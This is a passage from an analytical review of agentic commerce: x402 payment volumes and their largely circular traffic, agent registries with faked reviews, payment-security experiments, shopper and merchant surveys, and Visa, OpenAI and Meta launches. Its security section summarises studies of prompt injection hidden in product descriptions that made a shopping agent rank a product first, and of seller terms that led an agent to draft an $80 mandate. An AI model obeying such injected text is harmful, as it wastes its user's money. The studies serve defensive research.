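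Some of the money with no named seller may have paid for real work. Virtuals Protocol runs a service in which clients pay into a shared escrow account, which holds the money until an agent finishes the job. These payments would be hard to match to a seller in the catalog. Virtuals' facilitator handled $4.3 million of the $44.1 million.

The bottom of the range, $187,861, is also uncertain. The true figure would be lower if a seller bought from itself with wallets that the researchers failed to link. Still, that estimate is close to what the companies found when they counted only identifiable trade.

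The researchers also used statistical models to sort the unattributed payments. Seven people judged a sample of 500 payers from summaries of their behavior, and the researchers trained three models on 438 of those judgments. By majority vote, the models flagged 87.8% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. This result deserves little weight, because the judges could easily have mistaken honest agents for fakes, and the models would have learned the same mistake. The 87.8% is also a share of wallets, not of dollars paid. The researchers keep the result out of their main figures.

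### What the buyers' habits suggest

For another clue, the researchers measured how much each payer's activity rose and fell over the day, on a scale where zero means a steady rate around the clock. The median was 0.79 for payers of catalog services outside any known group, compared with 0.12 for internal payers and 0.08 for fictitious ones.

The most believable buyers therefore kept roughly human hours. They may have been developers who ran agents while at work, which would make them real customers but not the machines running around the clock that advocates of micropayments usually describe. The median time between their first and last payments was only 16 days.

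The growth in late 2025 came from fewer wallets making more payments. The number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December, while average payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. Growing demand from new customers would normally increase the number of payers. The rise in June 2026 came mainly from a single payer and a single recipient.

A new version of x402, released on 11 December 2025, had no visible effect on the number of payments. Developers take time to adopt new software, so this is only weak evidence that better infrastructure doesn't attract buyers. But PING and the self-payment campaign each changed payment totals within days.

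On Solana, the researchers could count only transfers in which a known facilitator paid the network fee. They found 49.5 million, worth $9.0 million. One recipient received 65% of the transfers, and a single address provided the initial funding for 57% of the paying wallets.

### What was for sale

In June 2026, Coinbase's catalog had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but they used only 811 receiving addresses. Two sites that appear to produce listings from templates accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them.

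Of the 811 addresses, 624 had received a payment, 249 had earned at least $10 and 97 at least $100. A seller can get its first payment by testing its own service, so the $10 figure is a better guide to how many had customers.

The researchers also sent one request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings. Just over half, 474, replied with working payment terms. More may be in operation, because the test used only the simplest type of web request and some services may expect another.

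This suggests that use may also be low because there isn't much worth buying. Sellers have little reason to build good services until there are buyers, and buyers have little reason to set up wallets for services like these. Cheaper payments help only if the cost of payments was keeping buyers or sellers away.

### Other studies of x402 payments

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* reached a much more skeptical conclusion than *The Web4 Agent Economy*, which describes x402 on Base as an active market of frequent, low-value payments. A third study, by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, examines a single contract, SettlementRouter, that handles some x402 payments on Base. Its data now extend to 1 September 2026.

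| Study | Period | Payments | Value | Paying wallets | Receiving wallets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* | 17 September 2025–23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 491,587 | 116,781 |
| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,049 | 16,892 | 84,314 |
| Shen and colleagues | November 2025–1 September 2026 | 432,913 | $130,171 | 7,079 | 1,341 |

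*The Web4 Agent Economy* matches each payment to a USDC transfer with the same payer, recipient and amount. This is good evidence that the payments took place. But the study doesn't check whether the payer and recipient had the same owner, so it can't support the claim that x402 is an active market.

It also counts five sellers for every buyer, which is suspicious. Bitquery counted a similar number of receiving addresses in July, and few of them received anything the next month. Most of these "sellers" are therefore probably not businesses with regular customers.

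The same study has better evidence on the problems developers face. It used AI models to categorize 377 of the problem reports that developers had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, about projects that combine agents and blockchains. Missing security controls came up in 118 reports, and poor documentation and installation problems in 72 each. Only nine were about payment settlement, and the examples involve software that delivered work without collecting the money or rejected a valid payment, rather than slow or expensive settlement.

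These reports come from people who were already building something, so they leave out anyone who never started because of fees. They also cover many projects that have little to do with payments. Even so, if slow settlement were a serious daily problem for developers, more of them would probably have mentioned it.

Shen and colleagues studied a very small part of x402, but their results show how misleading total volume can be. Almost 80% of the $130,171 they studied moved on one day, 4 December 2025. Somebody sent $9,997 through the contract, and the money then split in half at each step, into payments of about $4,999, $2,499 and $1,250. If both halves keep moving, each step adds another $9,997 to the total, so after four steps about $10,000 is counted as $40,000 of volume. The researchers estimate that at least 42% of that day's total was the same money counted again.

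The contract's busiest month was March 2026, when it processed 240,098 payments worth only $326 in total. At the gas costs estimated earlier, processing them would have cost about $250 to $620, which may well be more than the purchases were worth. By August, the monthly count had fallen to 1,098. Many x402 payments go directly from buyer to seller without using this contract, so the decline doesn't show that x402 use fell overall.

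### The agent registries

Agents that buy from sellers they have never dealt with need a way to tell good ones from bad. ERC-8004, the standard behind the public registries of agents, is meant to help by giving each agent an identity on the blockchain and letting other addresses leave reviews.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Only about 12,000 agents, or 7%, had both a valid registration file and a declared service. The share was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. Declaring a service doesn't prove that it works.

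Later counts are larger but differ from each other. Shen and colleagues found 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September, while *The Web4 Agent Economy* found 386,665 on 26 blockchains on 3 August. The lower count shows fewer agents on Ethereum and Base than Xiong and colleagues found in May. Registrations don't normally disappear, so the public data service used for the lower count probably omits some.

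The reviews are even less informative. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. During the study period, 93.8% of reviewers on Base never made the type of USDC payment that x402 uses. Some could have paid in another way, but 90.6% of reviewers on Base were in groups whose members got their first money from the same source. When the researchers removed these groups' reviews, 87% of the rated agents on Base had none left.

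Low transaction costs are partly to blame, because the fees that make one-cent purchases practical also make it cheap to fake a good review. Leaving a review on Base typically costs 0.27 cents, and one top rating is enough to lift the median agent's average score above 90 out of 100. This is a serious problem for micro commerce, because paying for each call is most useful when an agent buys from many unfamiliar sellers, which is when it most needs honest reviews.

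The registries also give some idea of what agents earn. Xiong and colleagues could clearly attribute payments to some agents on Base, and those agents had received a median of 70 cents and an average of $16.74. The totals for some agents are too low, because the researchers left out payments to wallets that several agents shared. They also couldn't trace payments through the Virtuals escrow account, which pays agents at addresses that don't match those in the registry. Of the 669 reviews on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 led to that account.

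### What the blockchain doesn't record

Most of what agents buy may not appear in any of these studies. Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, a recorded talk, describes agents as already using paid APIs and AI models and buying things for customers. A software company could easily spend $5,000 a month on AI models for its agents and pay by card, by invoice or from a prepaid account. None of that spending would appear in the x402 totals, though it would equal a quarter of the $20,000 a month that clearly reached named sellers.

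Even stablecoin purchases can be missing from blockchain data. With Coinbase's batch settlement, a thousand purchases might appear as one payment. If more sellers adopt this method, the number of payments on the blockchain could fall while agents buy more.

The records also don't show whether the seller delivered anything. They leave out purchases that never happened, whether because the owner gave up on setting up a difficult wallet or because the agent found nothing worth buying.

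The low totals don't prove that agents have little use for small purchases. Agents may be making these purchases through ordinary accounts, or something other than settlement may be stopping them.

### Cheap settlement was already available

The claim that agents are waiting for faster and cheaper settlement is harder to defend. Throughout the period Ling's team studied, a buyer on Base could send a cent within seconds, and a facilitator usually paid the gas fee. If fees and delays had been the main obstacle, these conditions should have attracted a growing number of independent buyers, but most of the payments were circular.

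Visa could reasonably reply that buyers and sellers take years to adopt a new way to pay, so nine months is too short a test. Cheap settlement may also still prove necessary for micro commerce. But Visa's reply implies that adoption now depends on good services, trustworthy sellers and buyers who know about them, and another cut in fees would do little to provide these. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that the open question is what makes an agent's service worth paying for.

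## Experiments on payment security and on how agents buy

Trust is easier to test than adoption because researchers can build a small shop, send an agent to buy from it and see what goes wrong. Such experiments in 2025 and 2026 found ways to get services without paying, ways to steer agents toward bad purchases, and odd patterns in how agents choose. Faster settlement would help sellers with some of the unpaid services but would do very little about the bad purchases.

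### Getting more than the buyer paid for

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* tested Coinbase's four official x402 software kits, its facilitator on Base, and a payment system for AI services from Thirdweb, which makes software for blockchain developers. The researchers attacked only accounts and services they controlled. They found four kinds of mismatch between payment and delivery:

| Flaw | Where they tested it | Result | Proposed fix |
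|---|---|---|---|
| Seller accepts a payment for one item as payment for another at the same price | Their own test seller | 100 of 100 rounds | Buyer signs the specific request as well as the amount |
| One payment, two deliveries | Coinbase's facilitator | 3 of 50 rounds | Facilitator locks each permission at first use |
| Buyer's spending allowance doesn't cover the work done | Thirdweb's system | 46 of 50 answers unpaid | Set the money aside before starting work |
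| Seller delivers faster than the facilitator can settle | Thirdweb's system | 45 of 50 answers unpaid | Refuse requests that the system can't bill |

Sellers can deliver the wrong item because the buyer's signature covers the amount and the recipient but not the item. None of the four kits properly checked that the item was the right one. The seller still gets the right amount, so the damage is small unless the item was sold out or restricted to certain customers. In Coinbase's catalog, 331 of 868 websites offered several items at the same price.

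The larger losses involved AI services that charge by the length of the answer. The seller can't know the price until the answer is finished, so it starts delivering before settling the payment. In the allowance test, the seller delivered 4.7 cents' worth of text and received 0.1 cents. The researchers blame an exhausted allowance for all 46 failures, but the four successful payments had used only about a tenth of it. The rest would have covered several more average answers, so something else probably contributed.

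These tests show what a dishonest buyer could do, but they don't measure how often buyers do it. Blockchain records can't settle that either, because they don't show what the seller delivered. One developer did report that four of five simultaneous requests had received the same proof of payment. The researchers told Coinbase about the flaws in November 2025 and Thirdweb in January 2026, so either company may have changed its software since.

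Faster settlement has some value here. Most of the unpaid deliveries happened because the seller handed over the service between checking the payment and settling it. A seller can avoid this by holding back the answer until the payment settles, which took a median of 1.1 seconds on Arbitrum, the blockchain in the Thirdweb tests. A faster blockchain would shorten that wait. But it wouldn't stop a seller from accepting a payment for the wrong item, and a seller who waited would still have done the work if the payment failed.

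The paper also describes a pricing problem that no payment system can fix. Some AI models do a lot of hidden reasoning before they give a short answer, and the seller has to pay for it. Suppose the seller sets a price P from the visible answer alone, and producing that answer can cost anywhere from C_min to C_max. A buyer with an easy question pays P/C_min times the seller's cost. On a hard question, the seller's cost is C_max/P times the price. Multiplying the two gives:

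(P/C_min) × (C_max/P) = C_max/C_min

The price cancels out, so lowering one ratio always raises the other. If the cost ranges from one cent to nine cents, the best compromise is a price of three cents. Buyers then pay three times the cost of the easiest questions, and the seller recovers only a third of the cost of the hardest. The seller can still break even if most questions are easy, but a hostile buyer will ask only hard ones. Charging for the hidden reasoning would avoid the problem.

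The researchers built a version with defenses against every flaw except the item mix-up, because fixing that requires changing what the buyer signs. No attack succeeded in 500 trials, so they calculate that the true success rate is probably below 0.6%. However, they describe 100 of the 500 requests as normal queries and another 100 as queries that just needed a lot of reasoning. If only the other 300 were attacks, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1%. The trials also covered only attacks that the researchers thought of.

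### Personal data in payment requests

An x402 payment can reveal information about the buyer even when the money goes to the right place. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) points out that a payment request can include the page's address, a description and a reason for the purchase. The seller and the facilitator receive this text before settlement. If an agent buys a medical record, for example, the page's address might contain the patient's name.

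Stantchev built a filter that removes personal data from a request before it leaves the agent's software, and tested it on 2,000 artificial payment records containing 875 pieces of personal data. The best version found 83.4% of those pieces. It caught every email address, bank account number, card number and US Social Security number, but only 55.1% of people's names.

At those rates, the filter missed about 145 items, nearly all of them names. Software that recognizes names relies on capital letters and the surrounding sentence, but a web address such as "/records/john-smith" has neither. A simpler filter that only looked for fixed patterns found no names.

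The perfect scores probably overstate how well the filter works, since the test data used a few standard formats that are easy to match. The test also doesn't measure how much personal data real x402 payments leak, because Stantchev put personal data in about 36% of the records based on an estimate of real traffic.

### Misleading an agent before it pays

The signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can show that nobody changed an order after the user approved it, but not that the agent chose well.

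In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this with prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text an AI model reads so that the model follows them instead of its user. They built a shopping system on the first version of AP2, ran it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a product description contained hidden instructions to favor that product, the agent ranked it first in all 10 trials. Without the instructions, the agent made no such mistake in 10 trials.

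In another 10 trials, a dishonest user tried to get other customers' data, and the system revealed some in two of them. Because these samples are small, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate as low as about 69%, and two out of ten with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

The ranking result is worrying because any seller can write a product description. But the user still had to approve the cart in this version of AP2, so a top ranking didn't guarantee a sale. The data leak was more a flaw in the test system than in AP2, since the system sometimes accepted a user's claim to be somebody else. An ordinary access check outside the AI model should prevent that.

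A later version of AP2, version 0.2, released in April 2026, lets an agent buy while the user is away and adds protection against someone using the same mandate twice. Google has also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, according to the AP2 website.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to the new version of AP2 and rates eight of them high risk. The ratings describe a worst case because they assume that nobody has added any defenses. There was no complete public AP2 system to test, so the researchers built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk threats.

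In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The seller states in its terms that checkout may need "headroom" up to $80, and the agent prepares a mandate with an $80 limit and no named recipient. The user approves it, leaves, and pays $80 for the same camera, with every signature valid. The attack works only if several things go wrong, including an earlier change that made the agent's own approval rules too lenient and a user who doesn't question the $80. Aviv and colleagues suggest using fixed rules outside the AI model to reject any limit above the user's, and showing the exact maximum on the approval screen.

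Checks at the time of payment deal with a different problem, which is someone reusing a valid mandate or redirecting it to another seller. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay simulated such attacks on the first version of AP2. A system that checked only the signature and expiry date stopped none of them, while one that also checked the seller and the task, and accepted each mandate only once, stopped them all. The difference is unsurprising because the weaker system had no check that could have caught these attacks, but it does show that the fix is simple.

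### How agents choose what to buy

Agents can also buy badly when nobody is attacking them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated a market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The researchers ran each experiment five times with models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

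Each purchase's score was its value to the customer minus the price. An order that met every requirement was worth twice its average price, and any other order was worth nothing. Suppose a meal costs $10 on average and the customer needs parking. Buying it for $9 at a restaurant with parking scores $11, while buying it for $8 at one without parking scores minus $8.

When the search tool gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With a more realistic search, the leading commercial models still did better than always buying the cheapest matching meal without checking for things like parking.

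Agents got worse results when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. The total score fell 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 result may understate what the model can do, because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many the search returned.

Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. The speed that mattered in this market was the seller's reply speed, not settlement speed. The scores include no payment fees, so agents made these mistakes even when payments were free.

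Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied more closely how agents choose products. They built a mock online shop that showed eight versions of a product in two rows of four. For each of eight product types, such as toothpaste and washing machines, they created 500 pages with randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and labels. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose one product per page.

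From these choices, the researchers estimated what would happen to a product that an agent picks 10% of the time:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A product's position also affected the agents' choices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top helped its seller about as much as halving the price. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect, and it persisted when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

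The same estimates give a rough idea of how much payment fees matter to a shopping agent. If a seller with a 10% share stopped paying a 3% card fee and cut its price by the full 3%, its share would rise to about 10.5%, a far smaller gain than it would get from an "Overall Pick" label. Lower fees might still help the seller's profits, but they would rarely change what the agent buys.

Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to agents. In each test, the researchers had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. This made no clear difference in three-quarters of the tests, but the gains in the rest were often large, up to 23.6 percentage points. On average, the product's share rose by 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

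Changing a product's features at random is a good way to learn what causes a choice, but these experiments left out parts of a real purchase. The mock shop had no product pages, and the agents knew nothing about the user's tastes. The Microsoft market used invented businesses and had no customer reviews. Neither study tested people on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether agents shop worse than their users would. People also favor products near the top of a page, and the agents' sensitivity to price was similar to published estimates for human shoppers.

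All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures probably don't describe current agents. Newer models in the mock shop made fewer plain errors, such as missing the cheapest of several identical products, but their preferences could shift rather than fade. After one update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom one. A seller, or an owner relying on an agent, would need to repeat these tests after each update.

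### What spending limits can do

An owner who can't be sure an agent will choose well can still limit its spending. Zhang and colleagues describe several places to set the limit. A token allowance caps the total that another party can take from an account. A programmable wallet can apply more detailed rules, such as an hourly maximum or a list of approved actions. Stantchev's software instead puts the limits next to the agent, with a maximum per payment, per day and per website.

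If the owner allows two cents per payment and $5 a day, an agent that falls for a trick can make 250 bad purchases before it has to stop, and the owner loses $5. With only the two-cent limit, the total loss would have no ceiling. The daily limit caps each day's loss but won't help the owner notice the problem, and $5 a day would come to $150 in a month.

An agent that can use the signing key directly may be able to bypass a spending limit in the software beside the key, but a limit in the wallet or the token contract still holds. In the Thirdweb allowance test, the buyer's account never paid more than its allowance, however much the agent requested. The seller bore the loss instead.

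These checks would not noticeably slow an agent, though waiting for a person to approve each payment would. Lan and colleagues' mandate checks took an average of 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 payments a second, and Stantchev's data filter took under 6 milliseconds for 99% of requests. The combined x402 defenses in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* added about 28 milliseconds to a request that took a second and reduced the number of requests the system could handle by 8.3%. They also raised gas use by 29.5%, which would add less than a tenth of a cent per payment at the earlier estimates for Base.

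There is much less evidence on how much money the limits save. Stantchev describes spending caps but tests only the data filter, and Zhang and colleagues classify the options without measuring them. The arithmetic of a cap is simple and hardly needs an experiment. It would be more useful to know how often caps block purchases the owner wanted, because an owner who keeps reaching a limit will probably raise it.

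A cap also doesn't prevent bad purchases within the limit the user approved, such as the $80 camera. An allowlist, which restricts the agent to sellers the owner has approved, does more to prevent payments to strangers. But it also blocks one-off purchases from unfamiliar sellers, which paying per call suits best.

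## Surveys and commercial launches

Most people have not decided to let an agent spend their money, even within a set limit. Shoppers say in surveys that they would let an agent compare products but want to approve the payment themselves. Merchants and payment companies mostly cite fraud, unclear rules and lack of trust as the obstacles. Respondents rarely mention fees or settlement speed, partly because pollsters rarely ask about them.

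### Who ran the surveys

Most of the available figures come from Visa. It commissioned PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which covers shoppers, merchants and acquirers. Visa (2026) and the polling firm Morning Consult also surveyed American adults and business managers for a study released on 2 April. In September, Visa (2026) released a "Trust Index" based on a Harris Poll survey. FinWave Japan's *Visa、SFFでAIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備とステーブルコイン送金など4施策を発表* (2026) reports Visa's figures for three Asia-Pacific countries.

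| Survey | Pollster | Dates | Sample | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Shopping Index | PYMNTS Intelligence | January–March 2026 | 5,241 consumers, 1,185 merchants, 150 acquirers | US, Brazil, United Arab Emirates |
| Business study | Morning Consult | 29 January–6 February 2026 | 2,000 adults, 512 business decision makers | US |
| Trust Index | Harris Poll | 26–28 May 2026 | 2,065 adults, about half of them per brand on the payment question | US |
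| Asia-Pacific survey | Not given | Not given | Not given | Singapore, Australia, Japan |

The combined consumer figures from PYMNTS Intelligence mostly describe Americans. For a $300 purchase, 55% of Americans, 43% of Brazilians and 33% of people in the Emirates wanted no AI involved in choosing how to pay. The combined figure is 52%, so American answers must carry at least about three-quarters of the weight.

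### What shoppers would hand over

In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for products and compare them, and 44% would let it start a purchase that they then approve. Support for letting an agent pay depends heavily on the question:

| What people agreed to | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Give an agent full autonomy | 6% | PYMNTS Intelligence |
| Trust generative AI to handle payments | 23% | Harris Poll |
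| Let AI spend on its own without limits | 27% | Morning Consult |
| Give an agent access to saved payment details | 35% | PYMNTS Intelligence |
| Let AI complete a purchase | 38% | Morning Consult |
| Trust Visa to handle agents' transactions | 61% | Harris Poll |
| Let an agent buy, given the right safeguards and benefits | 61% | PYMNTS Intelligence |

The two 61% figures measure different things. PYMNTS Intelligence asked people about eleven conditions under which they might let an agent order for them, such as a price falling below a set level. No more than 22% accepted any one condition, so the 61% must combine people who accepted different ones. It doesn't mean that 61% would accept any particular product.

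Visa presents the other figure, 61%, as a rise in trust from 23% once Visa secures the payment. But this compares a type of technology with a well-known brand, and trusting Visa to process a payment isn't the same as wanting an agent to make one. When Morning Consult asked a fairer question, 35% trusted AI backed by a payment network and 28% trusted an independent agent, a gain of 7 points instead of 38. The larger gain probably reflects people's good opinion of Visa more than their willingness to let software spend their money.

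The Asia-Pacific figures show the same gap between using AI and letting it buy. Generative AI use ranges from 67% of people in Japan to 90% in Singapore, but only 20% to 30% across the three countries trust AI to buy household goods they purchase routinely. These should be among the easiest purchases to delegate, since the buyer knows the product and a mistake costs little. PYMNTS Intelligence similarly found that 17% were willing to let an agent automatically reorder something they had bought before.

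*Visa's $4T Bet* (Vaughn, 2026) cites a survey from outside Visa, in which Product.ai found in April that 14% of consumers trust AI to make purchases without verification, and 42% wouldn't trust an agent with a purchase above $25. Vaughn doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions, but the results are close to Visa's own less favorable figures.

PYMNTS Intelligence also asked what would make people comfortable with an agent acting on its own. The most common answer was human support if something goes wrong (40%), followed by approval before any purchase (37%), protection of personal and payment data (34%), and easy cancellation, reversal or dispute (33%). About a quarter said nothing would make them comfortable. Speed and low fees weren't among the options, so the survey doesn't measure whether shoppers care about them.

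The survey answers fit badly with the claim that agents need faster settlement. Shoppers' most popular condition for letting an agent order automatically was a 24-hour cancellation window. Sellers can offer this through refunds with any payment method, and faster settlement doesn't help them do so.

### What merchants and acquirers reported

Among merchants, 44% named protection against fraud and unauthorized purchases as a condition for dealing with agents. Another condition, transparency about how agents rank products, was named by 38%, while the ability to set rules for agents and "low cost and minimal complexity" were each named by 37%. Among small and medium-sized merchants, slightly more (39%) named low cost and minimal complexity.

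This is the closest thing to a complaint about fees in the merchant survey, but a merchant could have meant card fees, the price of new software or the work of installing it. Settlement speed wasn't on the published list.

The acquirers, who handle card payments for merchants, answered a more direct question about what stops them from supporting agents' purchases:

| Barrier | Share of acquirers |
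|---|---|
| Regulatory uncertainty | 68% |
| Risk frameworks | 51% |
| Fraud | 51% |
| Unclear standards | 47% |
| Uncertain consumer demand | 43% |
| Uncertain demand from business clients | 40% |
| Old infrastructure | 32% |
| Gaps in tokenization | 31% |

With 150 respondents, each figure could be off by about eight percentage points, but regulation's lead is too large to be due to chance. In the same survey, 92% of acquirers were confident they could adapt their existing systems. PYMNTS Intelligence concludes that the main difficulty isn't technical.

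Acquirers have reason to be optimistic about the systems they sell, but in the survey nearly half expect to need entirely new capabilities, and 55% named payment authorization and routing as an area where they would need them. So payment infrastructure does need work, but the work acquirers describe is mostly to approve the right purchases and stop fraud.

Merchants have a more basic problem, since an agent has to get onto a website before it can pay. Only 23% say they can clearly tell AI-driven visits from human ones, and 15% have product data that agents can easily read. Forestell adds that the security systems merchants built to stop bots often block legitimate agents too, because the agents resemble attackers.

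Mastercard executive Sabrina Tharani makes the best case that infrastructure is the obstacle. In PYMNTS's *Why Building AI Agents Is No Longer the Hardest Part* (2026), she argues that AI is getting better at shopping faster than commerce is adapting to let it buy. Her description fits a store that mistakes a customer's agent for an attacker, but a faster blockchain or a lower card fee can't fix that problem.

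On 10 September, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International launched a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework for identifying agents that buy on someone's behalf, though each company keeps its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026). Competitors rarely cooperate on something they consider unimportant, so the joint launch is better evidence of their priorities than the speeches are.

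The Morning Consult study found that 53% of business decision makers would let an AI agent negotiate prices or terms with another agent, and 88% would share price or inventory data with business AI systems. Neither figure measures willingness to let an agent pay, so the study is less helpful about businesses than its headline figures suggest. Also, 55% said they were familiar with "B2AI commerce", a term Visa was promoting in the study, so some respondents may have said yes too readily.

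### AI shopping without AI payments

People plan to use agents much more than they do now. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 48% of online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase, and 64% expected to use a shopping agent at least occasionally within two years. The 64% figure is a prediction and may include people who only want help searching.

Visa has been too optimistic before. In a December 2025 announcement, it said 2025 would be the last year consumers shopped and checked out alone, and predicted that millions of people would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season.

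Nine months later, at a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September 2026, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, sounded much less certain. He said Visa was seeing adoption "for shopping, but not yet for autonomous payments". According to PYMNTS, he said people use AI to compare and choose products but still go to the seller's website to pay.

McInerney said the barrier was trust. Sellers need to know that an agent is legitimate and that a customer has authorized it to buy. Customers have to trust the agent with their money and financial information. He cited the Trust Index, in which about three-quarters of people didn't trust AI platforms to pay on their own. He did not blame card fees or settlement times.

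Other executives reported little activity. In PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (June 2026), Karan Katyal of the payment company Adyen described activity in the industry as barely above zero. That month, Visa's finance chief, Chris Suh, told Fortune (2026) that he was "hesitant to lean into" stablecoins and agentic commerce too much, because the vast majority of Visa's business was unrelated to them.

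These statements are believable because the speakers would benefit from reporting fast growth instead. The explanation that trust is missing deserves more caution, since Visa sells identity checks and fraud prevention and was about to buy BioCatch, a company that helps protect people's identities. PYMNTS (2026) reports the same explanation from Mastercard, but Mastercard sells similar services. Merchants' difficulty recognizing agents is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a card company's opinion of how people feel.

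### Visa's launches

On 2 July 2026, Visa (2026) announced that agents had made live purchases from independent merchants in Europe, after earlier tests at controlled storefronts. Each agent browsed a merchant's site, chose products and started the purchase within limits the cardholder had set. The cardholder authenticated each transaction with a passkey, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helped the merchant recognize the agent.

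Visa lists 31 card issuers whose customers completed these purchases and names four merchants: Frasers, Cleverbridge, BrickDepot and the travel company lastminute.com. It doesn't give the number or value of the purchases, so the announcement would be accurate even if each issuer's customers had made only one. The chief executive of lastminute.com said it was "early days" and spoke of a pilot.

Visa's Asia-Pacific program also began with card issuers. Visa launched it on 30 April so that issuers could test agents' purchases in a controlled environment (Visa, 2026). By November, more than 100 issuers in ten markets had joined, according to FinWave Japan.

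Merchants joined later, when Visa opened the acceptance phase on 18 November with more than 50 partners, including acquirers, payment providers and selected merchants. Visa plans to add others through 2027. The partners are assessing their existing systems and testing live purchases to find gaps. The tests cover how to recognize a trusted agent, how to support it from product search to after-sales service, and whether tokens, authentication and transaction processing work. If this groundwork was only starting in November, it is unsurprising that agents weren't buying from many shops in September.

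Visa's list of AI companies is also growing. Forestell reported more than 100 partners in September, and PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in late October that nearly 50 were in production, a number Visa expected to double in the coming months. Forestell gave two examples of products already in use, Amazon's "Buy for Me" and Meta's smart autofill. Autofill, as its name suggests, helps a person complete a checkout, so a partner can be in production without an agent that buys things by itself.

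Visa's agent wallet, Visa CLI, is for developers (CLI stands for command-line interface, which lets users control software by typing commands). Cuy Sheffield announced its new version on X on 22 November, according to PYMNTS. The wallet is closer to micro commerce than the rest of Visa's rollout, because a developer's agent is more likely to need a paid API than consumer goods.

Except for the wallet, Visa describes the progress of these launches by counting companies. That count can double while very few people use the products. Suppose Visa reaches 100 AI partners in production and each brings in 1,000 purchases a day. That would be 100,000 purchases a day, about 0.01% of the roughly 900 million daily payments on Visa's cards.

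Even a count of purchases wouldn't show how well a product works. A company could announce a million orders without revealing that a person had approved every one, or that few customers had ordered again. It would also help to know how many orders people canceled, returned or disputed. If a product works well, buyers should come back and gradually stop checking its choices.

### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy products inside a ChatGPT conversation. Vaughn reports that OpenAI scaled it back in March 2026, when only about 12 merchants on Shopify, a platform for online stores, had gone live. People who could buy in the chat did so at about a third of the rate usual on merchants' own sites.

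These numbers may be unreliable. Vaughn lists a report by The Information among the sources but doesn't say which source each number comes from, and Forkast, the publisher, bills Vaughn as a "Forkast mind", which suggests that the article may be machine-written. The comparison of purchase rates is also imperfect, because someone asking ChatGPT about tents may be months from buying one, while someone on a camping store's website has often already decided to buy.

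If the account is roughly right, though, it is some evidence against the idea that payment infrastructure is the main obstacle. The payment step already worked, and the buyer was present to approve it. The low purchase rate suggests that many shoppers didn't find the chat a better place to buy, and the small number of merchants suggests that selling there took more effort than it was worth, or more than OpenAI had expected.

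OpenAI continued to work on purchasing. By late July, it was expanding a partnership with Visa to provide payment tokens and fraud monitoring for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. In September, it launched personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. On 2 December, it opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

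Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure doesn't measure purchases, and many users may want Muse for other things.

These agents could still make Visa's holiday prediction come true. If a fifth of those Muse users let it complete one purchase, that would be two million people. But Visa predicted a number of consumers, not a share of spending, so it could be right even if each of them made only one small purchase.

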